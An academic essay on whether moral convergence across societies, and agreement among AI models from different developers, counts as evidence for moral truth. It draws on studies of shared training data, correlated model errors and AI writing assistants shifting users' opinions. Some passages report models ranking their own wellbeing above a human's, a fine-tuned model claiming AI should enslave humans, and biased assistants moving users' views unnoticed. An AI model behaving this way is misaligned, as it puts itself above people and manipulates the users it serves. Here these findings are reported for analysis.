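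Liberal norms may also have spread because they solved new problems of cooperation. Factories, global trade and fast communication bring people of different ethnicities into constant contact, and equal treatment makes it easier for them to deal with one another. If so, societies with similar problems should adopt similar norms, and the norms may weaken when the problems change. Huemer could reply that illiberal norms can solve such problems too. The Soviet Union industrialised without becoming liberal, and South Africa ran a modern economy under apartheid for decades. These cases are awkward for Huemer too, but he can attribute them to bias, whereas someone who thinks that industry requires equality has to explain how these economies functioned without it.

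Hopster thinks the demand for consistency played a large role in the shift. In an example he takes from the philosopher Victor Kumar, a dog owner who eats meat but condemns dog fighting turns against factory farms when she can find no relevant difference between the two. Similarly, once a society has accepted equality for some people, others can demand it on the same grounds. This would explain why changes on separate issues fit together, which Huemer thought only realism could explain.

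The pursuit of consistency does not by itself explain why values became more liberal. Someone who respects his own tribe but not outsiders is inconsistent only if there is no relevant difference between them, and Huemer regards the claim that there is none as a moral insight, not a truth of logic. Hopster accepts that this is a moral premise. He adds that people can also become consistent by respecting fewer people, and sometimes have.

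### Self-interest and empathy

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, attributes the liberal direction of the shift mainly to self-interest. Most people in a hierarchy are near the bottom, and they dislike living with exploitation and the threat of violence. When they gain enough power to resist, they demand better treatment, and society becomes more liberal.

Cofnas also disputes Huemer's claim that illiberal views dominated human history. Anthropologists have recorded no group of nomadic hunter-gatherers that lets one man give orders to another, and all such groups have strict rules for sharing food. If our distant ancestors lived this way, men treated one another roughly as equals for most of the human past, although they were often merciless to outsiders. Farming then made large hierarchical societies possible, and these exterminated or absorbed the hunter-gatherers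 they met. On this account, the modern shift is partly a return to older values, which makes it harder to compare with the growth of scientific knowledge.

The decline in violence may not reflect a change in values. In pre-Columbian America, 13.4 percent of hunter-gatherer skeletons show signs of violent injury, compared with 2.7 percent of Inca, Aztec and Maya skeletons. Cofnas thinks the difference arose because states were better at keeping the peace. He also notes that the American murder rate had fallen by about half since the early 1990s, though nobody would claim that Americans had come to disapprove of murder more strongly.

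Self-interest doesn't explain why people support equality for others. Cofnas thinks one group's success inspires the next. For example, Elizabeth Freeman, an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, successfully sued for her freedom after hearing a reading of the state's 1780 constitution, which declared all men free and equal. He also thinks people in safer societies become more sensitive to violence and quicker to sympathise. Abolitionists appealed to sympathy by distributing drawings of the conditions on slave ships. Some realists regard empathy as a way of perceiving moral truths, but Cofnas replies that natural selection favoured it because it led our ancestors to help relatives and return favours.

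This explanation predicts that groups who can cause trouble or attract sympathy will gain protection first, and distant foreigners last. History roughly fits this prediction. The American colonists demanded liberty while keeping slaves, and the French revolutionaries proclaimed equality but banned women's political clubs in 1793. Cofnas observes that even now no mainstream politician proposes sharing a country's wealth with the whole world according to need. Huemer's account doesn't predict this order, though he mentions favouring one's compatriots as a bias that people have only partly overcome.

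Huemer could point to cases in which powerful people gave something up. Women could not vote for their own suffrage, so male legislators and voters had to agree to it. Many people have also become more concerned about animals, which cannot protest. Cofnas can attribute both changes to empathy, but a theory that explains some cases by self-interest and others by empathy is compatible with very many possible histories.

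Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, agrees with Cofnas that the shift is no evidence for moral facts that are independent of what anyone wants. But some philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes hold that moral truths are truths about how rational people can best achieve their own ends. David Gauthier, for instance, argued that people who need one another's cooperation should accept constraints that treat everyone fairly. If a theory of this kind is correct, self-interest leads people toward moral truth. Arvan thinks Cofnas's history supports such a theory, because it predicts that unfair arrangements will be unstable, with the people they exploit resisting until fairness is in the rulers' interest too.

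Many people would deny that morality is only enlightened self-interest, and Arvan admits that some kings and slaveholders may have benefited from injustice throughout their lives. But a weaker version of the point doesn't depend on his theory. On almost any view, a way of life is good partly because of how people fare in it, and people usually know when others are abusing them. Slaves who ran away or rebelled acted out of self-interest, but their actions were still evidence that slavery was bad for them. Cofnas's explanation therefore does less to debunk liberal values than he supposes, because it traces them to self-interest, which responds to how people's lives are going.

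The complaints of the oppressed are better evidence than the contentment of the three settlements, because a designer who had taught people to be content would have eliminated such complaints. But people also fight to keep their privileges. As Cofnas says, which side prevails depends on who has more power.

### Whether moral facts improve the explanation

Leffler (2024), in *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, assumes that moral progress has happened and argues that this progress counts against Huemer's kind of realism, which holds that moral facts cause nothing and that people know them by intuition. This contingentist challenge extends Street's dilemma from natural selection to social and psychological influences, such as group loyalty and the opinions of the people around us. Realists who think these influences lead people towards the moral facts have to explain how, but facts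 that cause nothing are unlikely to be part of a good explanation of social change.

Leffler considers the hypothesis that trade between countries improves their citizens' opinions of one another and so makes them more peaceful. This hypothesis makes a testable prediction about when attitudes should change. Huemer's account predicts that some people will have more moral insight than others, but not who they will be or when they will appear.

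Huemer answers part of the challenge by comparing ethics with mathematics. We know some mathematical facts even though they, like moral facts, cause nothing. He claims that the injustice of slavery made its abolition probable, without physically causing it, because people tend to correct their moral errors over time and to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust. His critics doubt the tendency to correct errors. The comparison with mathematics offers limited support for it, because mathematicians from any culture can check a proof, whereas nothing so decisive settled the dispute about slavery.

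Leffler's argument leaves open whether liberal values are correct by some other standard. Leffler thinks the argument favours views that connect moral truths more closely with ordinary facts or with people's attitudes.

### One wave, technology and pressure to conform

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest three other explanations of past moral progress: a single contingent wave, technology, and pressure to conform.

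If the shift was a single wave, liberal values spread from a few societies that happened to be powerful when the world became closely connected. Another culture's values might have spread if history had gone differently. A set of beliefs can also spread widely without being correct. Christianity and Islam each reached several continents through conquest, trade and sincere conversion, but they contradict each other on central matters, so at least one of them is wrong about those matters.

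Huemer's account, unlike this one, implies that societies outside the wave would eventually have become liberal without it, but hardly any stayed isolated long enough to test this. He could point to people who reached similar ideas much earlier, such as Mozi, a Chinese philosopher of the fifth century BC who condemned wars of aggression and argued for impartial concern for everyone. But Mozi's school later died out, so his example shows only that people can reach such ideas independently, not that societies tend to adopt them.

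Technology could push societies in the same direction even without contact between them. Industrial technology altered work, family life, war and communication together, so it could have caused many moral changes, though Huemer doubts that one economic change could explain so many. If technology is responsible, values may change again when technology does. A government that no longer needed most of its citizens as workers or soldiers might have less reason to respect them. Huemer would expect moral gains to be more durable.

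If people adopted liberal values only because of pressure to conform, they would profess those values more than they held them and abandon them when the pressure stopped. Many African states became independent around 1960 with elected governments, and a large number had one-party or military rule within about a decade, which fits this explanation. But independence did not lead to a general return of legal slavery. Huemer could take this as a sign of real conviction, although a government that restored slavery would also have faced condemnation abroad.

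### Whether the trend has continued

Huemer wrote that democracy appeared poised to take over the globe. In 2019, Hopster observed that some countries had become less committed to liberal values over the previous decade. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates governments every year, reported in 2025 that there were 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024. This was the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies.

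A few decades of decline can't refute a trend that Huemer traces over centuries. But if the rapid spread of democracy in the twenty years before 2010 supported his account, the reversal since then must count somewhat against it.

A 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. It found that national values had moved further apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries had drawn away from the rest. Within regions, however, values had become more alike. These results are compatible with the worldwide liberal shift Huemer describes, because every country could have become more tolerant while the Western ones did so faster. But they fit influence between neighbours better than the discovery of the same truths everywhere.

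### The evidence that remains after counting diffusion

Suppose a society is 1.1 times as likely to become liberal if liberal values are correct as if they are not. If 190 countries had become liberal independently, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 73 million. If one had become liberal and then imposed its values on the other 189, the ratio would be 1.1. The actual ratio is somewhere in between, because some later adopters compared the alternatives and could have refused. If the 190 countries amounted to ten independent judgements, the ratio would be about 2.6, which would raise an outsider's credence that liberal values are correct from 0.5 to 0.72.

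Huemer can't make up for the countries' lack of independence by counting issues instead. He emphasises that the changes on slavery, torture, suffrage and war all express one idea, equal respect for persons. If that idea caused all these changes, they are no more independent of one another than countries that copied each other.

The best evidence for his view comes from people who accepted liberal values against their own interests and without outside pressure, such as slaveholders who freed their slaves while slavery was still profitable and men who voted to share political power with women. Historians would have to study these cases one by one to find out why people changed their minds, and there are surely fewer of them than one would guess from the worldwide totals.

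Slaves, women and colonised peoples knew the older arrangements from experience, so their complaints are strong evidence that those arrangements were bad. The complaints are weaker evidence that liberal societies are the best alternative.

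## Agreement among AI models from different developers

AI language models are populations shaped by known designers. Each widely used model comes from a company that trained it to answer moral questions in a particular way, yet competing companies' models often give similar answers. If the companies had worked independently, this agreement would be stronger evidence for those answers than any one model's opinion. Here, a model's values are the preferences and moral judgements it expresses with some consistency, whether or not it cares about anything.

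### How a language model acquires its values

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, its developer collects trillions of words from websites, books and computer code and adjusts the model until it predicts them well. To predict what people write about theft or divorce, the model has to learn what people think of them. Different developers draw on overlapping collections of human writing. Many start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and most use far more English than any other language. Pretraining text is therefore a shared influence, like the utopian author whom the designers of the three settlements had all studied.

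A pretrained model will continue any kind of text, whether a threat or a sermon. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers. People wrote the early examples, but developers now also use answers from other models. In 2023, for instance, researchers at Stanford turned Meta's Llama model into a chatbot called Alpaca by training it on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. Models' output also ends up on the web, where later developers collect it for training.

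A model trained on another model's answers picks up whatever those answers express. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a trait can also pass through seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, but only if both models started from the same base model. Models that different companies pretrained separately are therefore unlikely to have picked up one another's values in this hidden way. But chatbots built on the same base model may share more than their visible training data would suggest.

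In the next stage, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to give answers that people would prefer. This trains the model directly for approval, much as the island's designer revised the lessons until the children said they were glad. Several developers have bought ratings from the same companies, such as Scale AI, and most want raters to reward helpful answers and penalise harmful ones. Some developers have a model do part of the rating by following written principles, which also have common sources. For the list it published in 2023, Anthropic borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and from rules that DeepMind, a competitor, had written for its own chatbot.

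Developers also learn methods from one another's papers, hire one another's staff and want to avoid lawsuits and scandals. Their legal obligations differ, however. China, for example, requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". If Chinese and American models agree on something that their governments view differently, we can rule out legal pressure as the reason, but not their shared training text.

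### Preferences that models share

In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models on 1,079 moral dilemmas. Each dilemma had six possible actions, one for each of six concerns that some psychologists use to classify moral judgements: care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. All the models chose the caring or fair action most often and seldom chose the one based on loyalty or sanctity. This ranking roughly matches the morality of rich Western democracies, and Jotautaitė and colleagues think the models absorbed it from their training data because Western companies developed them.

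The dilemmas may have contributed to the agreement. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote them all and scored the drafts, and the researchers kept fewer than half. They acknowledge that it was hard to make all six actions equally attractive, and that good examples are easier to come up with for care and fairness than for sanctity. If the sanctity options were weak, almost any reader would have chosen something else. Human answers to the same dilemmas would show how much of the models' preference came from the options.

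Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They used these choices to estimate how much each model favoured each outcome, then compared the estimates across models. The better two models did on a general test of knowledge, the more alike their preferences were. Mazeika and colleagues think overlapping pretraining text is the likely cause.

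Some of this trend may only reflect more consistent answers. Mazeika and colleagues also found that weaker models showed indifference and contradicted themselves more often, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random variation makes two sets of preferences look less alike than they are. Suppose the stable preferences of two models have a correlation of 0.8. If the random share of the variance in each model's scores falls from half to 5 percent, the measured correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.76, even though the stable preferences are no more similar.

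Training also produced preferences that few people would defend. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. OpenAI presumably wanted neither preference, so a developer's good intentions do not guarantee that all of a model's values are good.

Models give similar replies even to requests that have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests that users had typed into a chatbot, then converted the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. When they compared these lists, replies from different models were on average 71 to 82 percent similar. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

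Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these percentages mean little without a proper comparison. Two replies to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if they express different ideas. They found that 20 to 32 percent of such pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8. Replies in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But nobody had collected people's replies to the same requests. In 2025, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' responses were much more alike than people's.

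Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5 percent of the replies compared it to a river. Time drew some of the least varied replies of the twelve topics they tried. No fact about time makes a river the correct metaphor, so shared training can evidently produce strong agreement on a question with no correct answer.

### Judgements that change with wording and language

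If a model's training tracked moral truth, its verdict on an action should not depend on how the question is worded. Jotautaitė and colleagues found that models' verdicts often did depend on the wording. GPT-4o rarely chose the action based on sanctity from a list of six, but accepted it comparatively often when it was the only option. These answers are compatible, since an action can be acceptable without being the best. Llama-3-70b's answers are harder to reconcile, because it often chose the action based on authority from a longer list but rejected it when it was the only option.

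Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models a moral questionnaire in eight languages and found that their answers varied considerably with the language. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, found similar shifts in 13 publicly downloadable models. The paper also compared the models' judgements on one set of dilemmas with those of people from each language community. The match was closest in English, at 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models may understand Hindi less well, so the low score need not reflect different values.

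The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues found that one Chinese model, Qwen3.5-27B, appealed mainly to consequences in its explanations in every language except Hindi, where duty came first. They also compared more than 26,000 responses with training text and found that only about 3 percent of the wording matched exactly, so the models were not reciting what they had read. But people can take a general outlook from a book without memorising its sentences, and models trained on the same text may do so too.

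Older models also tended to attribute similar views to people in different countries. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested how five small models described opinion in different countries on 19 issues, such as divorce and euthanasia. The variance between countries was 0.075 in surveys but between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models' descriptions. A companion study, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-4o and some other newer models matched the surveys more closely. Both studies test how accurately models describe other people's values, and a model could describe the world's disagreements about divorce perfectly while expressing the same opinion as every other model.

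### Shared mistakes as a measure of dependence

Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence about whether models are independent. Two models that each answer 90 percent of true-or-false questions correctly will agree on 82 percent of them even if their errors are independent. Shared mistakes are more informative because they can't be explained by both models being right. With an answer key, researchers can check directly whether models' errors are independent given the correct answer.

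Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much more often models agree than their accuracy would lead us to expect. Let o be how often two models agree and e how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Their similarity is then

(o − e) / (1 − e).

If the two models above agree on 91 percent of the questions instead of 82 percent, they score 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

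Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models. On one test with four possible answers per question, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models shared many errors even when their makers and designs differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which an outsider going by company names would have counted as two sources, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

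Later studies measured how strongly models' errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used models to judge which of two answers was better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined models' rough estimates of quantities, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined their forecasts of real events. The last column below gives the result of the formula for the effective number of sources.

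| Task | Models | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 out of 3 |
| Judging answers | Ten judges built from five small models | 0.18 | 3.8 out of 10 |
| Estimating quantities | Small models | 0.59 | 1.7 out of 30 |
| Forecasting | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 out of 3 |

By comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Combining models from different companies helped very little in Hossain and colleagues' tests. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. Adding weaker models helped more, because their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. If three leading models were equally dependent on each other when answering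 moral questions, three endorsements with a likelihood ratio of 3.2 each would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 5, instead of the 33 they would have if they were independent.

Pairwise correlations can still miss an influence that affects every model at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2 percent), about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. This is a small number of problems, and the result doesn't show that the models gave the same wrong answers, since some problems may just have been too hard for all of them.

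Some of the shared mistakes may be correct, because good models will agree on the right answer even when the answer key is wrong. Kim and colleagues took their questions from MMLU, a widely used test, and Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors.

Errors in the answer key inflate the correlation most for the best models, which make few mistakes of their own. Suppose that several judges each misjudge about 4 percent of the pairs of answers they compare, independently of one another, and that the key is wrong about another 4 percent. The judges will appear to be about 92 percent accurate and to have an error correlation of 0.46, even though their own mistakes are unrelated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an accuracy of about 92 percent and a correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues found that adding errors to the key hardly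 changed their results, but they tested this on the small models, whose own mistakes greatly outnumber the key's.

Errors in the answer key cannot explain most of the mistakes that weaker models share, because these models make far more mistakes than the key contains. Two plausible causes are shared training text and questions that would mislead almost anyone. Hossain and colleagues further trained several small models with a common method that rewards preferred answers, and found that this did not make the models' errors more alike. The cause of the stronger correlation among leading models remains unknown.

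### The missing answer key for values

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers cannot count shared moral errors in the same way, but they can use human judgements instead. Hossain and colleagues repeated their test on paired answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training models to be safe. The same three leading models matched its labels only 71 percent of the time, and their departures from the labels had a correlation of 0.60.

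If three models all reject the same human label, they may share a bias, or they may have noticed something the people missed. A shared bias would count against treating them as independent sources, while a shared insight is what we would expect if they had made a moral discovery. We would face the same ambiguity if we graded early opponents of slavery against their neighbours' opinions, since their best judgements would count as errors.

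Even without knowing the right answers, researchers can count some of the errors that models share by looking for contradictions. If a model calls an action permissible under one wording and wrong under an equivalent one, at least one of the verdicts is mistaken. Researchers could test whether models from different developers change their verdicts in the same direction when the wording changes. If they do, the models share an error. Jotautaitė and colleagues found that some models were much more consistent than others, so at least part of this instability is specific to each model.

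Correlations between models' factual errors are the best available guide to how independent their answers to moral questions are, but they could overstate that independence. Developers can check a model's arithmetic against the right answer, which pulls separately trained models towards the truth. When they train a model's values, they usually judge its answers by raters' approval or written principles. If developers use similar raters and principles, nothing corrects the errors these share. But developers who want different things from their models could make the models' values less alike than their factual errors.

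### Where developers' models differ

In 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 generated requests in which two legitimate principles conflict, such as helping a business make money and treating people fairly. The models' responses differed significantly on more than 70,000 of them. Anthropic's models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility and Google's models tended to prioritize emotional depth, while models from OpenAI and xAI put more weight on efficiency.

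In this respect the models resemble the sixty societies that approved of the same seven values but seemed to rank them differently. The researchers chose requests that were likely to divide the models, so the figures don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. But they show that shared training leaves many moral questions open. Agreement on how to settle a difficult conflict is therefore better evidence than agreement that fairness is good, because the models could more easily have disagreed about the conflict.

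The models' rankings differed by company, which suggests that developers' choices affect how a model ranks its values. If five models from one company all rank honesty above kindness, that may reflect a single decision by their developer. An outsider weighing agreement as evidence should therefore count developers rather than models, then lower that count to account for the training text and methods that developers share.

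### Whether models agree because they describe the same world

A more favourable explanation is that the models agree because they are all learning about the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and called it the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects. A model represents each word or picture internally as a list of numbers. Two models have similar representations if they treat the same things as alike, for example if both place apples closer to pears than to trains. Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model predicted text, the more its representations resembled those of models trained on pictures. Because text and pictures are very different kinds of data, the researchers argued that the resemblance came from the world that both depict.

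The resemblance was modest, scoring about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and later tests have given mixed results. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated the representations of one language model into those of another without using any matching examples, which would be very hard if the two had nothing in common. But in 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores regardless of what the networks have learned. Much of the apparent convergence disappeared when they corrected for this, although text models and image models still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours.

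If the hypothesis is right about facts, models from different developers are like the ten laboratories that agreed on a boiling point, whose shared methods did not determine their answer. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models' values may converge as their descriptions of facts do.

A photograph of a fire and a sentence about it resemble each other because the fire affected both. The difficulty in extending this to values is that the goodness of a way of life would have to affect what people write about it. It may do so indirectly. People write a great deal about hunger, loneliness and pain, and models can learn from this which conditions make people miserable. When models from different developers agree that isolation harms the elderly, their agreement is evidence about a morally relevant fact. A conclusion about how to treat the elderly also requires the premise that such harm is bad,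 which nearly everyone already accepts.

Models also learn what people approve of, but people can approve of things that are wrong. If several developers had trained models on everything people wrote before 1700, the models would probably all have learned that most writers accepted slavery. They would have agreed because they described those writers' views accurately, and their agreement would not have been evidence that slavery was acceptable.

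Developers can also change a model's values while leaving most of its knowledge intact. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and the change carried over to situations not in the training data. Training can also produce much worse values. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the resulting model's answers to unrelated questions sometimes included the claim that AI should enslave humans. An outsider would have to investigate whether the settlements' lessons could also lead people to approve of a much worse life. For language models, we already know that similar methods can produce very different values, so a model's knowledge of the world does not determine its values.

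Agreement among models that care and fairness matter more than loyalty and sanctity is weak evidence that they do, because much of the training text and most developers favour care and fairness. If there is an 80 percent chance that these influences would have produced the same ranking even if it were wrong, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1.25, however many models agree. Someone who has already considered what people think should give the models' agreement even less weight, to avoid counting the same opinions twice. Agreement would be stronger evidence for a judgement that most of the training text rejects and no developer asked for, because the models' shared influences would then have pushed them the other way.

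## How widely used AI systems make people's views more alike

Populations can lose their independence long after their values have formed. Suppose the settlements on the island, in the valley and in the desert develop apart for a century, and then people in all three start asking the same AI system for advice. If they later agree on something new, the system may be the reason, even though people from different settlements have never met.

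Much of the world has begun to consult AI systems in this way. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to company figures in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Most of them probably ask about homework, recipes and computer code more often than about ethics. But a system can influence values even when no one asks it a moral question, for instance when it helps draft a speech.

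### From a model to its users and back

The influence could work in four steps:

1. Many people consult the same system.
2. Its suggestions change what they write.
3. Writing in this way changes what they think, and perhaps what their readers think.
4. Developers train the next system partly on this writing.

*Doom Researching* (2026) explains why this loop might narrow people's views as well as circulate them. A language model mostly produces text that is typical of its training data. People who rely on it see less text that is atypical, so their own writing becomes more typical too, and a model trained on that writing starts with a narrower range of views.

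People already write a great deal with AI. *Who Accommodates Whom?* cites an estimate that by early 2024 up to 17.5 percent of computer science abstracts showed signs of changes by a language model. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) adds that hundreds of millions of people now draft or refine text with AI, including in politics and law. A text can carry a model's views even when a person wrote every word. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films and writes an article around its list. Software that detects AI-generated text would not flag the article, even though its substance came from the model.

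### Effects on what people write

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested the second step with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. A little over half of the participants, chosen at random, received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed.

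The researchers then measured how similar the pieces were in meaning. Indian and American pieces on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The two averages were 0.44 standard deviations apart, which is between what social scientists usually call a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). The suggestions moved Indian writing towards the Americans' ordinary style more than they moved American writing towards the Indians'. A program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6 percent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 percent with them. For the leave requests, which don't mention local foods or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent.

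Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI suggestions often described its religious meaning and forms of worship. Those who had suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which could describe a festival almost anywhere.

The suggestions supplied about half the text of the Indians' pieces and 42 percent of the Americans', so some of this similarity is unsurprising. Two people who accept phrases from the same model will write more alike even if neither has changed her mind. The main significance test treated 6,960 pairs of pieces as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote the pieces, so the reported statistics overstate how certain the result is. Agarwal and colleagues gave everyone a questionnaire about values and used it to check that the Indians and Americans differed, but not to test whether the suggestions had changed anyone's values.

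Studies of creative work have found a similar loss of variety. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which AI help improved people's stories, especially those of less creative writers, but made the stories more alike. *The convergence paradox* warns against confusing effects on a group with effects on its members, since each text can become more creative while the set becomes less varied. Another review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reports that people who have seen an AI's ideas tend to produce similar ones. It adds that no single mechanism is known to link the various findings.

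### Effects on what people think

Changes in wording weaken agreement as evidence only if they change the views people express or hold. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People who received suggestions were about twice as likely as the unassisted writers to argue for the side the suggestions supported (an effect size of about 0.5).

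Everyone then answered a survey. Of the people whose assistant had favoured social media, 45 percent said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The effect on opinions was about 0.2 in each direction, less than half the effect on writing. Few people noticed the assistant's influence. Even when it disagreed with them, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

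Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which they expected few people to have entrenched views. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues have since run two more experiments with a total of 2,582 people. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a news summary, reports that the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, and that attitudes shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale. Warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift. AI suggestions can therefore change the moral opinions that people report, at least immediately after they finish writing.

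Whether the change lasts is less clear. Technology Networks reported that when the 2023 study appeared, its researchers were still investigating how long the effects persisted. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites research in which examples that contradict a stereotype reduced implicit bias only briefly, and notes that such attitudes are harder to change than weaker ones. Values that people learned as children may be similarly hard to change. But conversations with AI can have longer effects on factual beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had Americans talk with a version of GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in it fell by about 20 percent on average, and the change lasted at least two months.

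Even a small effect could produce agreement between countries if it lasted. Suppose 45 percent of a country's people support a policy, and a popular assistant shifts everyone's opinion in its favour by 0.2 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, support rises to about 53 percent. Several countries could go from minority to majority support this way within a few years. Their citizens would disagree as much as before, because everyone moved by the same amount. But someone comparing majority opinions across countries would find a new international consensus.

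This calculation assumes that the assistant pushes everyone in the same direction. The experimenters instructed their assistants to take sides, and ordinary assistants usually have no such instructions. But developers train ordinary assistants on human ratings, and *Helpful, harmless, honest?* argues that this training favours the values of the dominant social groups that tend to design the models. If so, users in every country would encounter the same slant.

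### The lock-in hypothesis

Part of the loop has been easier to study with simple judgements than with values. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their answer about 33 percent of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Using the algorithm made their judgements more biased.

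Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that repeated feedback between people and an AI system could entrench a belief so firmly that contrary evidence hardly affects it. In their model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own imperfect observations. Each person tells an AI what she believes, and the AI combines the reports and tells everyone the result. She treats this result as independent information, although it is partly based on her own report. She therefore counts her evidence twice and reports a more confident belief, which the AI includes in the next result it gives her.

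Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting another belief as much as one's own. Each trip through the AI and back multiplies the influence of an old opinion by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone's beliefs converge on the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new observations arrive at a constant rate, so the earliest observations eventually outweigh everything people learn later. With a hundred people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights exceed 0.1.

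Qiu and colleagues prove that above this threshold the group will settle on a false belief, but they count any estimate that is not exactly right as false. The average of a hundred people's unbiased first observations will usually be close to the truth. Lock-in would do more harm if the early opinions shared a bias, as opinions about slavery once did.

The threshold may also be hard to reach in a large population. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, it gives each a weight of 1/(N − 1), and the product equals λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than themselves.

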